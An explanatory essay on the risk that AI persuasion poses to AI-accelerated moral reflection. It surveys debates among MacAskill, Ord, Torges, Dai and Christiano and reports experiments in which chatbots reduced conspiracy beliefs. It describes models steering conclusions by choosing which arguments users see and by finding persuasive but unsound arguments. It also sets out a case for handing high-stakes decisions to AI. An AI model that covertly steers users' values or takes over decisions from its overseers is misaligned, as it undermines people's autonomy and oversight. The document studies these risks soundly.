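# AI persuasion as a danger in speeding up human moral deliberation

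## The proposal to speed up moral reflection with AI

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity would work out what is worth valuing before making irreversible decisions, such as how to settle other star systems. The philosophers Will MacAskill and Toby Ord brought the idea to a wider public between 2018 and 2020, and both imagined it lasting at least centuries. Some writers now expect AI to shorten it to years or even months, because AI systems can do a lot of thinking quickly. Large language models ("models" for short), which learn from text and can hold a conversation, come closest to this role today. Models also change people's minds, so people who use them for moral deliberation (weighing reasons to decide what is right or what to value) may reach conclusions that come more from the model than from their own thinking.

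### Why reflect first

The case for reflecting first starts from past moral mistakes. Wiblin and Harris (2018) opened their interview with MacAskill, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, by recalling that Immanuel Kant argued early for universal democracy but also ranked the moral worth of different races. MacAskill's own example is Aristotle, a committed and very able moral thinker who defended slavery by arguing that some people could not have good lives without it. MacAskill reasons that if such thinkers could be so wrong, people today are probably making errors of similar size. Such errors are also hard to notice. An engineer with a false theory of bridges will eventually see a bridge fall, but moral theories get no such feedback, and MacAskill thinks that only further moral reflection can expose the mistake.

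Space settlement could spread moral mistakes across the galaxy. Adelstein (2026) argues in *For A Deep Reflection* that if people had settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and that people leaving today might take factory farming. Even disagreements that look academic would matter enormously at that scale. For example, totalism values a population by adding up everyone's welfare, while critical-level views subtract a fixed threshold from each person's welfare before adding. If a civilization creates a billion people with a welfare of 1 each, and the threshold is 2, totalism gives this population a value of plus one billion and the critical-level view gives it minus one billion. A civilization that acted on the wrong theory could deliberately fill the galaxy with something bad. Adelstein adds that this argument doesn't require believing in objective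 moral truth, since careful thought can improve decisions about beauty even for someone who thinks beauty is subjective.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord makes reflection the second of three stages. Humanity first reaches "existential security", where the risk of extinction or an equally permanent disaster is low and stays low. Then it reflects, and only then does it pursue the future it has chosen. In the passages that MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*, Ord says humanity needs enough confidence in the broad shape of its goal, though not a finished ethics, before taking each step that might be irreversible. He suggests locking in as little as possible in the meantime.

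### From ten thousand years to a few months

In the 2018 interview, MacAskill suggested that perhaps ten billion people could debate for 10,000 years, which he considered short. Humanity may last for billions of years, and 10,000 years out of just one billion is like spending about seven hours of an eighty-year life deciding what to do with it. On another podcast that year, he suggested as long as a million years.

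In the proposal that came with those early figures, AI systems would do moral philosophy by producing arguments and perhaps new kinds of moral experience. Humans would still judge what is right and wrong, or would hand that judgement over gradually, perhaps over a very long time. MacAskill thought it reckless to tell obedient AI systems to figure out what is right and then do it, because that would close off humanity's options.

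Ord's guess was lower, at "centuries (or more)", during which ordinary life and most kinds of progress would continue. He compared this period to the Renaissance, whose intellectual projects ran for several centuries across many fields. He would allow longer for a decision about settling other galaxies, which would take millions of years to reach in any case. He also set a demanding standard for the result. It had to be a consensus that people could still be expected to share in a thousand years, not just an end to fighting between rival political camps.

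By 2024, much shorter periods were being considered in private. Aldred (2024), in *Long Reflection Reading List*, reported that participants in unpublished discussions took seriously a reflection lasting weeks, with many very fast AIs doing most of the thinking. The published reasoning behind such figures appeared a year later, when MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, compared the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the efficiency of running it improves about tenfold, so the effective number of AI workers grows roughly 25-fold. If AI and human researchers contributed equally at the start of a year, AI would contribute about 25 times as much as humans by the end. They conclude that AI could drive a century of technological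 progress in less than a decade.

The case for fast *moral* progress also assumes that AI will be good at ethics. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI could support or even outperform human reasoning about philosophy and ethics. They also expect the greatest acceleration in fields that advance by reasoning alone, such as mathematics, because slow experiments hold those fields back least. Ethics seems to be such a field, though it lacks the agreed methods of proof that let mathematicians check results produced quickly. The people involved also do not speed up, a mismatch that MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate by imagining people living through all of the last century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

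The newer term for the goal is "viatopia", a society that is on track for a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026) defines it more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. The long reflection is one possible form of viatopia. MacAskill does not make a long duration part of the concept, because AI far beyond human ability could do so much thinking that reflection "might not need to last very long in calendar time".

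*Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, an essay from the research organization Forethought, proposes that a busy and competitive world could begin moral reflection with small steps. The country that leads in AI might pause development for one month, find at the end that it needs another, and keep extending the pause. Or it might convene delegates from every country for a month to write a constitution for a world with advanced AI, and they might adopt a temporary one and renegotiate it a year later. The essay leaves the total length open because it depends largely on how much people defer to AI advisers. Reflection could take thousands of years if human decision-makers are unwilling to defer and want to go through all of it themselves, or it could be over in months. Stefan Torges, in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter of November 2026, likewise attributes the shrinking estimates to assumptions about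 AI's share of the work, but doubts that AI can speed up changes in what people value.

Adelstein makes the most direct case for the short version, arguing that AI-assisted reflection might at some point achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand. Humans are unlikely to be the best possible decision-makers, and Adelstein thinks so much is at stake that it is worth waiting for better ones. Adelstein replies to readers who doubt that more reflection helps by saying they should then want less of it, unless the present amount happens to be exactly right. A short reflection is also much easier to bring about, since people would have to hold back for only a year or two. One commenter on MichaelA's collection could see no way to stop everyone from acting on their own for 10,000 years without a totalitarian world government.

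A reader of Adelstein's essay objected that a long chain of reasoning tends to go astray if nobody tests it against experience, because any step may be wrong. If each step were 95% reliable and errors were independent, a chain of twenty steps would be sound only about 36% of the time. The reader concluded that moral reflection should run alongside expansion into space and should not much delay it. Even if one rejects that conclusion, the objection deserves more weight than it got. It is stronger against compressed reflection than against slow reflection, because AI would fit far more steps of argument between tests against experience.

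### The worry about persuasion

An assistant that could compress centuries of moral argument into months would have to find strong arguments, explain them clearly, and answer its users' doubts. A good persuader has the same skills. If the assistant's training or its owner biased it towards some conclusion, users could come to share that conclusion while feeling that they had thought the matter through. They would have little time to notice this, and might then make the irreversible decision that the reflection was supposed to help them get right.

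MacAskill and Moorhouse, who favour using AI in this way, list "super-persuasion" among the dangers of rapid AI progress. They note how much money goes into persuasion, with perhaps ten billion dollars a year spent on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising. They also fear that people will grow so wary of clever AI arguments that they ignore the good ones. On balance they expect AI to improve human reasoning, and they cite an experiment in which short conversations with a model weakened belief in conspiracy theories.

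Lukas Gloor, who writes on the philosophy of moral reflection, listed more specific pitfalls in a comment on Aldred's reading list. Some arguments may win people over by exploiting quirks of the human mind. An assistant built to be neutral still has to choose its words, and that choice can sway the listener. It may also press its advice too hard if it wrongly assumes it knows a person's values better than the person does. Wei Dai, who also writes often on these questions, objected to MacAskill's hope for a society in which the better arguments win. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better, Dai noted, and AI may well make this worse. So if a model moves a million people towards a moral view, there is no agreed test for whether they have learned something or merely been swayed.

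### Rational persuasion, manipulation and epistemic autonomy

One response is to look at how the model changed their minds. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats persuasion as influence on a belief or action that the person could in theory resist. This excludes coercion, which uses threats or other irresistible incentives, and exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. The paper divides persuasion into two forms, and its definitions cover anything an AI produces that is likely to shape, reinforce or change a user's beliefs, preferences or behaviour.

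*Rational persuasion* influences a person by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. *Manipulation* influences them by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making or "cognitive autonomy". Someone who plays on a friend's guilt to get a favour can be manipulating them without saying anything false. Neither definition requires that the system was built to persuade, so an ordinary assistant giving ordinary advice can fall under either.

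*Epistemic autonomy* is a person's ability to form and revise beliefs by judging the reasons for themselves. It is closely related to the cognitive autonomy in that definition. Rational persuasion preserves this ability, since the person can examine what the persuader offers and reject it, while manipulation bypasses or weakens it.

The two definitions depend on the method used, whether or not the conclusion is true. El-Sayed and colleagues describe someone who is persuaded by good reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal, to which the child turns out to be allergic. A manipulator can also steer a person to the right answer. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the two methods are hard to separate in practice. In their example, a fitness coach cites sound evidence on the benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session. Conversations with AI may be harder still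 to classify, because a model can adjust its approach to each reply and shift a person's view in small steps over a long exchange, mostly without any human reviewing what it writes.

### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

Persuasion experiments usually quantify how much people change their minds. In a hypothetical experiment, two hundred people rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree that eating meat is wrong. The researchers then randomly assign them to two groups. One group talks with a model that argues for the claim, while the control group talks with the same model about gardening. Afterwards, everyone rates the claim again.

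| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued with the model about meat | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Talked about gardening (control) | 41 | 43 | +2 |

The persuasive effect is the first change minus the second, or 12 − 2 = 10 percentage points (points on the 0 to 100 scale). The second change is subtracted because ratings drift even when nobody argues. People may have thought about the question since they first answered it, or may use the scale a little differently the second time. Random assignment makes this drift about equal in both groups, so the remaining difference is due to the conversation, apart from chance.

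An average shift of 10 points may mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that a fifth of the group moved by 50 while the rest stayed put. The model could produce the same average by giving users good evidence or by playing on their guilt, so researchers have to examine the conversations to tell rational persuasion from manipulation. A percentage change is also different from a change in percentage points. A 20% fall in a belief rating is a drop of 16 points if the rating starts at 80, but only 6 points if it starts at 30.

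## How help with reflection can become control of its outcome

A model can shape someone's moral conclusions without arguing for any of them. If it produces more arguments than the person has time to consider, the model will usually choose which ones they see. This choice matters more as AI speeds up reflection, because the number of arguments grows without any increase in the person's reading time.

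### From speed to lost authorship

Authorship is the degree to which a conclusion comes from a person's own weighing and not from the assistant's choices. The case that fast AI help reduces it runs as follows:

1. An AI assistant can supply relevant moral arguments faster than a person can weigh them.
2. As the supply grows, the person examines a smaller share of it.
3. The assistant chooses which arguments the person examines.
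4. A person's conclusion depends on which arguments they examine.
5. So as the supply grows, the assistant's choices decide more of the conclusion and the person's own weighing decides less.

Suppose a person can weigh 10 arguments an hour and has one hour. The assistant offers 20 arguments about a moral claim, and later 200. In both cases, a quarter of the arguments support the claim and the rest count against it.

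| | 20 arguments | 200 arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Share the person can examine | 50% | 5% |
| Arguments that support the claim | 5 | 50 |
| Supporting arguments in a random ten, on average | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Most supporting arguments the assistant can fit into ten | 5 | 10 |

With 20 arguments, even the most slanted selection of ten has to include five on the other side. With 200, all ten can support the claim. Even if each argument is true and relevant and the person weighs them all carefully, they will come away thinking that the case is one-sided when most of the arguments point the other way. An assistant searching for the selection that would move this particular person most also has far more to choose from. There are about 185,000 ways to pick 10 arguments from 20, and about 22 quadrillion to pick 10 from 200.

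The first premise is hard to dispute as a claim about how many arguments AI can supply. AI can also help people weigh arguments faster by explaining them well, but someone who doubled their speed to 20 an hour would still get through only a tenth of the 200. A better objection is that many of the 200 will be weak or repetitive. If they can be condensed to a dozen good ones, the person can examine nearly all of them. However, the assistant would normally do the condensing, and the person would have to trust that it left out nothing important.

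The second premise assumes a deadline. At 10 arguments an hour, a person needs 20 hours to get through 200, which is easy in a reflection that lasts for centuries. It is much harder to get through them all when there are many thousands of arguments and the decision is due in months. People can also weaken the third premise by asking for a random sample or by consulting a rival assistant. Twenty people could split the 200 arguments and finish in an hour, but each would then rely on the others' reports for 95% of the material.

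Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the moral question. If nearly all the good arguments favour one side, almost any fair selection will lead people to that side. Selection matters most on closely balanced questions, such as whether to accept totalism or a critical-level view, which are the questions a long reflection is meant for. Researchers could measure the effect of selection by giving similar groups assistants with different leanings and comparing the conclusions the groups reach. Experiments could separately test whether a larger number of arguments is more persuasive in itself.

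Even if the whole argument holds, the person's conclusions may not get worse. An honest assistant that picks the ten strongest arguments out of 200 makes an hour of reflection more useful than one that has only 20 to choose from. The person has less authorship of the conclusion but a better chance of being right. Much of the disagreement about AI-assisted reflection is about whether that is a good trade.

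### Learning and changing one's values

Torges (2026) argues in *How long is the long reflection?* that the trade is available for only part of reflection. Reflection involves both learning, which covers questions with factual answers, and what Torges calls "becoming", which means changing what one values and how one decides.

AI could speed up learning enormously. People who kept a role in decisions would then have to choose how much to defer to AI systems. They could defer completely in an instant, but understanding the new knowledge would take much longer. Torges expects deference to spread quickly, because the systems would keep proving right and people who deferred early would do better than those who held out. Most societies already defer to experts in this way.

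Becoming is different because hearing the result of reflection does not change what a person values. Suppose an AI simulates thousands of future versions of someone and reports that with more reflection they would give up their desire for revenge, or come to value filling the world with a particular crystalline structure. After hearing this, they still want revenge and still don't care about crystals. Torges thinks that only living through the process changes a person's values, and that this takes something like a human lifetime, or even several generations.

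Torges takes the crystal example and much of the reasoning from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) examines "idealizing subjectivism", the view that people should value whatever an idealized version of themselves would value. This had been Carlsmith's best guess about the nature of ethics, but the essay raises problems of circularity, indeterminacy and "passivity". Different ways of idealizing a person, such as giving them more facts or a thousand more years of life, may lead to different values. Choosing between these methods requires values, which the procedure was supposed to provide. And someone who only waits to learn what their ideal self would want neglects their own part in deciding who to become. Torges adds that averaging the results of several procedures wouldn't help, since someone would have to choose how to average them.

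Torges also draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative choices, such as becoming a parent, which change people in ways they can't fully know beforehand. An AI could describe life after such a change, but Torges argues that a person can't know it first-hand without having already changed. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, likewise concludes that AI cannot close this gap and make such choices rational. Villiger does see a role for AI in "hard choices", where neither option is better but the two are not exactly equal. There, AI can help a person create new reasons for one option and so commit to it. This is useful, but it also gives the assistant a great deal of influence over someone who could have chosen either option.

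Perhaps the AI could skip the simulations and simply predict what the person will choose. The difficulty is that the person hears the prediction before choosing, so it is accurate only if they still make the predicted choice after hearing it. Torges distinguishes three cases, which a decision about giving up meat can illustrate:

- Only one prediction would stay true. Say that the person will give up meat whatever the AI tells them. If they would have done so anyway, the prediction didn't help them decide. If hearing it tipped them over, it influenced them by some route other than reflection.
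- No prediction would stay true. A defiant person does the opposite of whatever they hear, so the AI can tell them nothing accurate about their choice.
- Several predictions would stay true. A suggestible person gives up meat if told they will, and keeps eating it if told they won't. The AI then makes the choice for them when it picks which prediction to announce. If they tell it how to pick, they are back to choosing for themselves.

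This argument shows that a prediction can't replace a decision, but it is weaker against using predictions as advice. A friend who warns "you'll regret this" may help a great deal, and Torges accepts that what an AI tells people can inform their choices. The suggestible person is the most important case for persuasion, because many people facing a hard moral question could be persuaded of more than one answer. An assistant that can predict what would persuade them can determine their answer while saying only true things. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes the resulting state, in which people seem to be making a meaningful choice while their capacity to make one is being weakened.

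Torges thinks that handing the whole decision to an AI doesn't help either, because the person still has to choose which AI. One AI would act on their present values, another on the values they would have after long reflection, and a third on the moral facts, if there are any. Torges also expects that a person's future self, after thousands of years of reflection, would seem extremely alien to them. Someone who hands over control today would have to live in the world that their future self wants while still holding their present values.

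### Why people accept a teacher's influence

Torges would have AI act as a mentor, coach, friend or artist in this process rather than an oracle. But human mentors also choose what their students see. A philosophy teacher might assign ten of many thousands of papers, and the five steps above imply that the student's conclusions then belong partly to the teacher. Few people object to this, so something about ordinary teaching must make the influence acceptable.

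One reason is that students have other sources. They can read papers the teacher left out, and next year they will have a different teacher with different opinions. They also have time to change their minds. Good teachers want students to be able to argue back, and they check this by asking for criticism of the assigned papers, including papers the teachers themselves agree with. An assistant could do this too. The influence becomes more worrying when one assistant selects nearly everything a person reads, and when the person has to act on the result before they can test it elsewhere.

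A student's later approval of a mentor's influence is poor evidence that the influence was good, because the mentor may have shaped the values behind that approval. Torges therefore thinks people have to judge mentors by their methods and the quality of the relationship. Auditors may be able to check some of these things in an AI system, but people would then need to know whether to trust the audit.

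*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021), written when GPT-3 was a leading model, compares AI with human influences. Barnes found little evidence that advertising or short political messages change people's minds much, and reasoned that evolution should have made humans hard to manipulate in brief encounters with strangers. Friends and partners probably have far more influence, but each has limited time to spend with other people, a limit that AI removes. In one of Barnes's scenarios, people use an assistant that is reliably right about everyday matters they can check. They come to trust it more than their friends on questions they can't check, and let it filter most of the information they receive.

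Being right about train times and tax rules is little evidence that an AI is right about population ethics, but people may come to trust it on both. Torges's prediction that AI will earn deference by being proved right is therefore somewhat concerning, even if deferring to AI is sensible where someone can check its answers.

Barnes guessed that persuasion on its own was about a tenth as great a threat as other failures to align AI with human intentions. But the essay's opening remarks suggest that the larger danger may come after people have solved alignment in a narrow sense, if they are still not "philosophically competent" enough to keep persuasive AI from distorting their reflection.

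### Corrupted values and hidden errors

Wei Dai had described that danger in more detail by early 2019. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and on "adversarial examples", inputs someone has tuned to make them fail. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai sees no reason why human values should be free of these weaknesses. A well-meaning AI might give people so much new power, so quickly, that their values no longer applied or gave essentially random answers. It might also offer them pleasures they couldn't resist, causing something like a stronger form of video game addiction. In trying to work out what they liked most, it would in effect be searching for inputs on which their values go wrong. And if they asked it for moral arguments, it might find some that are false but extremely persuasive.

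A simple model shows how even an honest search for arguments could control the outcome of a user's reflection. Suppose an argument's persuasiveness is the sum of its soundness and a surface appeal unrelated to soundness, and that both follow bell curves of the same width. If an assistant picks the most persuasive of many arguments, then on average half of that argument's advantage over a typical one comes from surface appeal. If the curve for appeal is twice as wide, the share rises to four fifths. A longer search finds arguments that are both sounder and more misleading. The user notices only how persuasive an argument is overall, and ethics has no proof checker to measure soundness separately.

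Dai also worries about people deliberately using their own AI to manipulate others' values in their favour. Training an AI to do this is fairly easy because it is easy to measure whether the target accepts the new values. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for about 30 million ten-minute practice conversations, at $20 an hour for the human participants. Training an AI to defend people is much harder, since nobody knows exactly how to tell manipulation from useful discussion. People could protect themselves by cutting off contact with everyone else, but Dai thinks this would badly damage their moral development.

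The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has debated this with Dai online. Dai worries most about an attack that looks like a normal conversation about philosophy but that an AI has tuned to lead to a chosen conclusion. It may contain a philosophical error that neither the target nor the target's own AI can detect. Christiano's main reply is that recognizing such a message should take about as much skill as producing it. If the attacker's AI generates many messages and picks the one it expects to work best, an equally capable AI on the other side can make the same forecast and warn its user.

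Christiano also gives a more formal version, in which X is the judgement a person would reach after ideal deliberation and X′ is the judgement they actually reach. The person's AI can't observe X, so it estimates X from X′. An attacker sends a message designed to distort X′. If the person's AI has all the information the attacker has, it can correct for the message. For instance, if it predicts that the message will raise agreement with a claim by 10 points whether or not the claim is true, it can subtract those 10 points. It will also treat X′ as weaker evidence than before. The attacker then can't push the AI's estimate in a predictable direction.

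This protects the estimate better than it protects the person, because the message may still have changed the person's mind. Christiano also notes that nobody has a definition of ideal deliberation, which is probably something people do together, and that the defending AI sees only the messages the attacker sent, not those it threw away. A series of persuasive arguments for X could therefore be the result of careful selection, or X could have good arguments in its favour. Christiano expects a defender to become suspicious after a few rounds of errors that favour the same conclusion, but the defender would have to recognize them as errors, and Dai doubts that it could do so on philosophical questions.

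Christiano also suggests reducing people's exposure to such messages. Senders might have to put down a deposit that they lose if a message turns out to be harmful, and people could postpone most moral deliberation until the fastest technological change is over. Postponing deliberation is close to the opposite of compressed reflection. Christiano compares the problem to cybersecurity and thinks it is not especially hard in principle but may be too hard for civilization to cope with in practice.

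In a discussion under Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, was more hopeful about unintentional corruption. Shah expected that an AI which accepts human correction would take care not to corrupt its overseers' values if the overseers cared about this and told it so. Dai replied that commercial competition pushes AI companies to give users what they ask for. An AI that is unsure might ask its user for guidance, but the question itself could influence the answer. Shah suggested that the AI could wait to ask risky questions until it and its overseers had worked out a theory of value corruption.

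Dai and Shah mainly disagree about whether AI can help develop that theory. Dai wants progress in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and which kinds of reasoning lead to true answers in it, so that AI can separate good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Shah thinks AI could help make that progress. Dai objects that metaphilosophy is itself philosophy, so an AI built before much progress has been made may not be good at it. Dai seems right that people would have trouble checking the AI's help, since a persuasive mistake about how to recognize good arguments would also affect how they judged every later argument.

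In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Dai concludes that humans need more than time to think. The essay lists human flaws that AI help alone may not fix, including overconfidence about philosophy and a weakness for flattery and plausible-sounding philosophical systems. Humans have somehow made progress despite these flaws, and Dai wants to preserve the conditions that allowed this progress and give nobody the power to end it. Toby Ord replied that this was largely how he saw the long reflection. Ideally, he imagines it lasting thousands of years before anyone builds superintelligence, with help from narrower tools such as theorem provers. Ord would make humanity safe from extinction first, whereas Dai doubts that it can be safe until the correction is mostly complete. A commenter added that the result of reflection depends on the path it takes, because everything people learn affects how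 they understand what they learn later. Whoever chooses the order in which people read therefore has some control over the outcome, even if people eventually read everything.

### The case for handing decisions to AI

The most direct opposing view is that good decisions matter more than having humans make them. Adelstein, who also argued for waiting while AI helps people reflect, defends this view under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions and keep revising their values in response to moral arguments.

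The case rests on three expected advantages of AI. Evolution shaped humans without regard to morality, whereas developers can try to make AI systems honest and compassionate to almost any degree. AI systems could also become far more intelligent than people and decide fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. On this view, ordinary human decision-making would waste most of the future's potential value. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of an ideal one, and that a world without such guidance would have less than 10% of the compromise world's value. If both guesses are right, a human-run future would have less than 1% of the ideal value.

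Bentham's Bulldog would wait to hand control to AI systems until people have strong evidence that the systems aren't hiding other motives, are good at philosophy, and are willing to keep changing their minds. The systems would also need stable preferences, enough intelligence for the decisions in question, and a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work such as running a company. If the handover happens early, humans should have a legal way to take back control. To guard against a company or government building an AI to serve its own interests, governments could require the leading companies' AIs to agree on a plan before acting on it.

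Many people would prefer that AI only advise and humans decide. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. People would probably follow moral advice that suited them and ignore the rest, so the errors that survived would be the ones they least wanted to correct. For example, if AI systems told them that the suffering of wild animals matters enormously, most people would probably not change how they act.

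One objection is that handing decisions over to AI takes away people's political voice. Bentham's Bulldog replies that societies already elect representatives and exclude children from voting, and that democratic participation may be valuable mainly for the decisions it produces. Most future minds may also be digital, and human control could leave them without a voice. Humans might keep the solar system to run as they liked, while AI decided how to use the far larger resources beyond it.

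If this is right, the loss of authorship is worth accepting. But the chess comparison leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is telling whether AI is better at philosophy. Anyone can see that Carlsen is better than a beginner, because he wins. For philosophy, Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers and designing benchmarks. An AI that had learned to produce persuasive but mistaken arguments might do very well in such a survey. Agreement between several companies' AIs would be more reassuring, though not if they had all learned the same mistake from similar training.

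Bentham's Bulldog expects people to ignore moral advice from AI when they dislike it, while those who worry about persuasion expect AI to change people's minds too easily. If people are as stubborn as Bentham's Bulldog thinks, AI advisers are less dangerous but also less useful.

### Whether moral facts exist and whether they motivate

Evidence about people's behaviour wouldn't settle the whole dispute, because the dispute also depends on two older philosophical questions. One is whether moral facts exist, as moral realists believe. The other is whether grasping a moral fact is enough to motivate someone to act on it.

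Torges accepts that reflection could consist entirely of learning if moral facts exist and grasping them is overwhelmingly motivating, but considers this combination of views a narrow case. People might then need only the facts and good reason to trust their source. But being told a fact may not be enough, since a person can accept an adviser's word that something is wrong without seeing why. On any weaker view of motivation, people also have to come to care about what they learn.

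Suppose instead that moral facts exist but often leave people unmoved. Torges infers that people would have to change before they acted on the facts, and that they may choose not to. Bentham's Bulldog infers that AI systems should act on the facts, since people won't, and adds that anything truly valuable is by definition worth caring about. Someone about to drink poison unknowingly has a reason to stop, because they would stop if they knew more. However, that information would serve the drinker's existing desire to stay alive, while the person who hears about the crystalline structure has no such value for the information to serve.

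Bentham's Bulldog proposes that, if there are no moral facts, AI should act as if it answered to a parliament of moral theories, with seats in proportion to what people would believe after ideal reflection. Totalists might get 50% of the seats, supporters of critical-level theories 20%, and those who give no weight to creating extra happy people 30%. But this proposal also faces Carlsmith's problem, because different ways of reflecting could produce different shares and someone has to choose between them. Torges fears an alien future, but Bentham's Bulldog fairly replies that values will drift a long way over such periods unless today's values are locked in, and few people would want to live under values that the ancient Egyptians had locked in.

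Whether moral facts exist also changes what is wrong with an assistant's hidden influence. If they do, people's own deliberation is useful mainly as a check on the assistant, and a better check could replace it. If they don't, there may be no correct answer apart from what people would come to value through a process they accept. An assistant that steers that process would then help decide the answer, and no later test could show that it had steered people wrong.

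## How one conversation changes a settled belief, in either direction

Belief in conspiracy theories is a good test of how easily AI can change people's minds, because it has a reputation for being almost immune to evidence. Psychologists often explain this by saying that the theories give believers a feeling they don't want to give up, such as certainty, control or uniqueness.

### Talking believers out of a conspiracy theory

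Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts at persuasion had failed because the evidence was too general. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two people may hold the same theory for quite different reasons. A model can respond to each person's own reasons. The researchers ran two experiments with American participants in early 2024, using GPT-4 Turbo, which was then OpenAI's latest model:

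1. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible, along with the evidence that had convinced them.
2. The model condensed the theory into one sentence, and the participant rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis left out anyone whose rating was below 50.
3. The researchers randomly assigned about 60% of participants to discuss the theory with the model. The others formed the control group and talked with it about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs.
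4. When the conversation was about the theory, the model received the participant's explanation and rating, with an instruction to persuade them that the theory was unsupported. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.
5. Participants rated the same sentence again straight afterwards. Those in the first experiment did so again after ten days and after two months.

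Belief fell by about 20% among people who discussed their theory, and by 1% to 3% in the control groups. The persuasive effect was 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory changed sides, rating it below 50 afterward, compared with 2% of the control group. People who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world moved less, by about 6 points, and people who trusted AI or public institutions moved further. After two months, the change in the first experiment had not measurably faded.

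The effect also spread to theories that nobody had discussed. Participants in the first experiment rated their belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. For the theories they had believed at the start, ratings fell by 9.4 points among participants who discussed their own theory and by 3.3 points in the control group. Most of that difference remained two months later. Participants may have become more doubtful about conspiracy theories in general, since the spread is hard to explain if they had only memorized a few rebuttals.

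By the definitions of El-Sayed and colleagues, this looks mostly like rational persuasion. Costello, Pennycook and Rand hired a professional fact-checker to examine all 128 claims the model made in a set of example conversations covering the 11 main types of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. The model did not significantly reduce belief in these. They made up only 1.2% of cases, so the estimated effect is very imprecise, but it differed significantly from the effect for the other theories.

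Some details of the 2024 article turned out to be wrong. Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis had not applied the screening rules as the article described, and that a code-merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The three researchers had reported the problems to *Science* themselves. Their correction archive of September 2026, part of *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, counts 2,044 believers with complete ratings, instead of the 2,190 in the original abstract. The corrected abstract still gives a fall in belief of about 20% that lasts two months, and it keeps the finding about unrelated theories. The more exact effect sizes above come from the original article, so they may change slightly. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science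 flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and students at Dartmouth College had reproduced the results in two experiments.

### Which part of the conversation changes minds

People might change their minds simply because a patient listener takes their theory seriously. To find out what mattered, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025), in *Just the facts*, gave 1,297 people one of eight versions of the conversation. The researchers told some participants that the AI aimed to change their minds, and asked others to debate it. In other versions, the model kept its explanations short, or offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. Belief fell in every version except the one in which the model tried to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

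The researchers also analysed which persuasive tactics the model had used, and only reasoning-based tactics helped explain who changed their mind. This is weaker evidence than the failed version, because the researchers did not assign those tactics at random, but it supports the same conclusion. People who were more willing to consider evidence against their own views also changed their minds more, which supports that conclusion too.

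Whether people think they are talking to an AI seems to make little difference. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert. In the expert group, 45% later described the speaker in terms that implied a human, and 21% suspected an AI. Both groups changed their minds by about the same amount. A separate team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), concluded in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots reduced such beliefs despite being perceived as AI, not because of it.

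Boissin and colleagues also included beliefs that conflict with expert opinion but involve no conspiracy, such as pseudoscientific claims. Ratings of these fell by 5 points, compared with 10 for conspiracy theories. The effect on one kind of belief may therefore be a poor guide to the effect on another, and moral beliefs could differ from both.

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a harder case because they are centuries old and closely tied to prejudice. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one of six such theories. One group discussed their belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was told to debunk it. A second group discussed working from home. A third only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The debunking conversation lowered belief by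 13.1 points more than the conversation about working from home and by 9.3 points more than the statement. About half of the change remained a month later.

The group that read only the warning helps to rule out the possibility that participants lowered their ratings to please the researchers or to avoid looking prejudiced, since they would then have lowered them after the warning too. Rabb and colleagues also found that among 112 people who discussed the "Great Replacement", a theory that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians, 60% of the supporting claims came from only one person each. A standard leaflet might therefore not work well, because it could address the popular claims and still miss most of what any particular reader believes.

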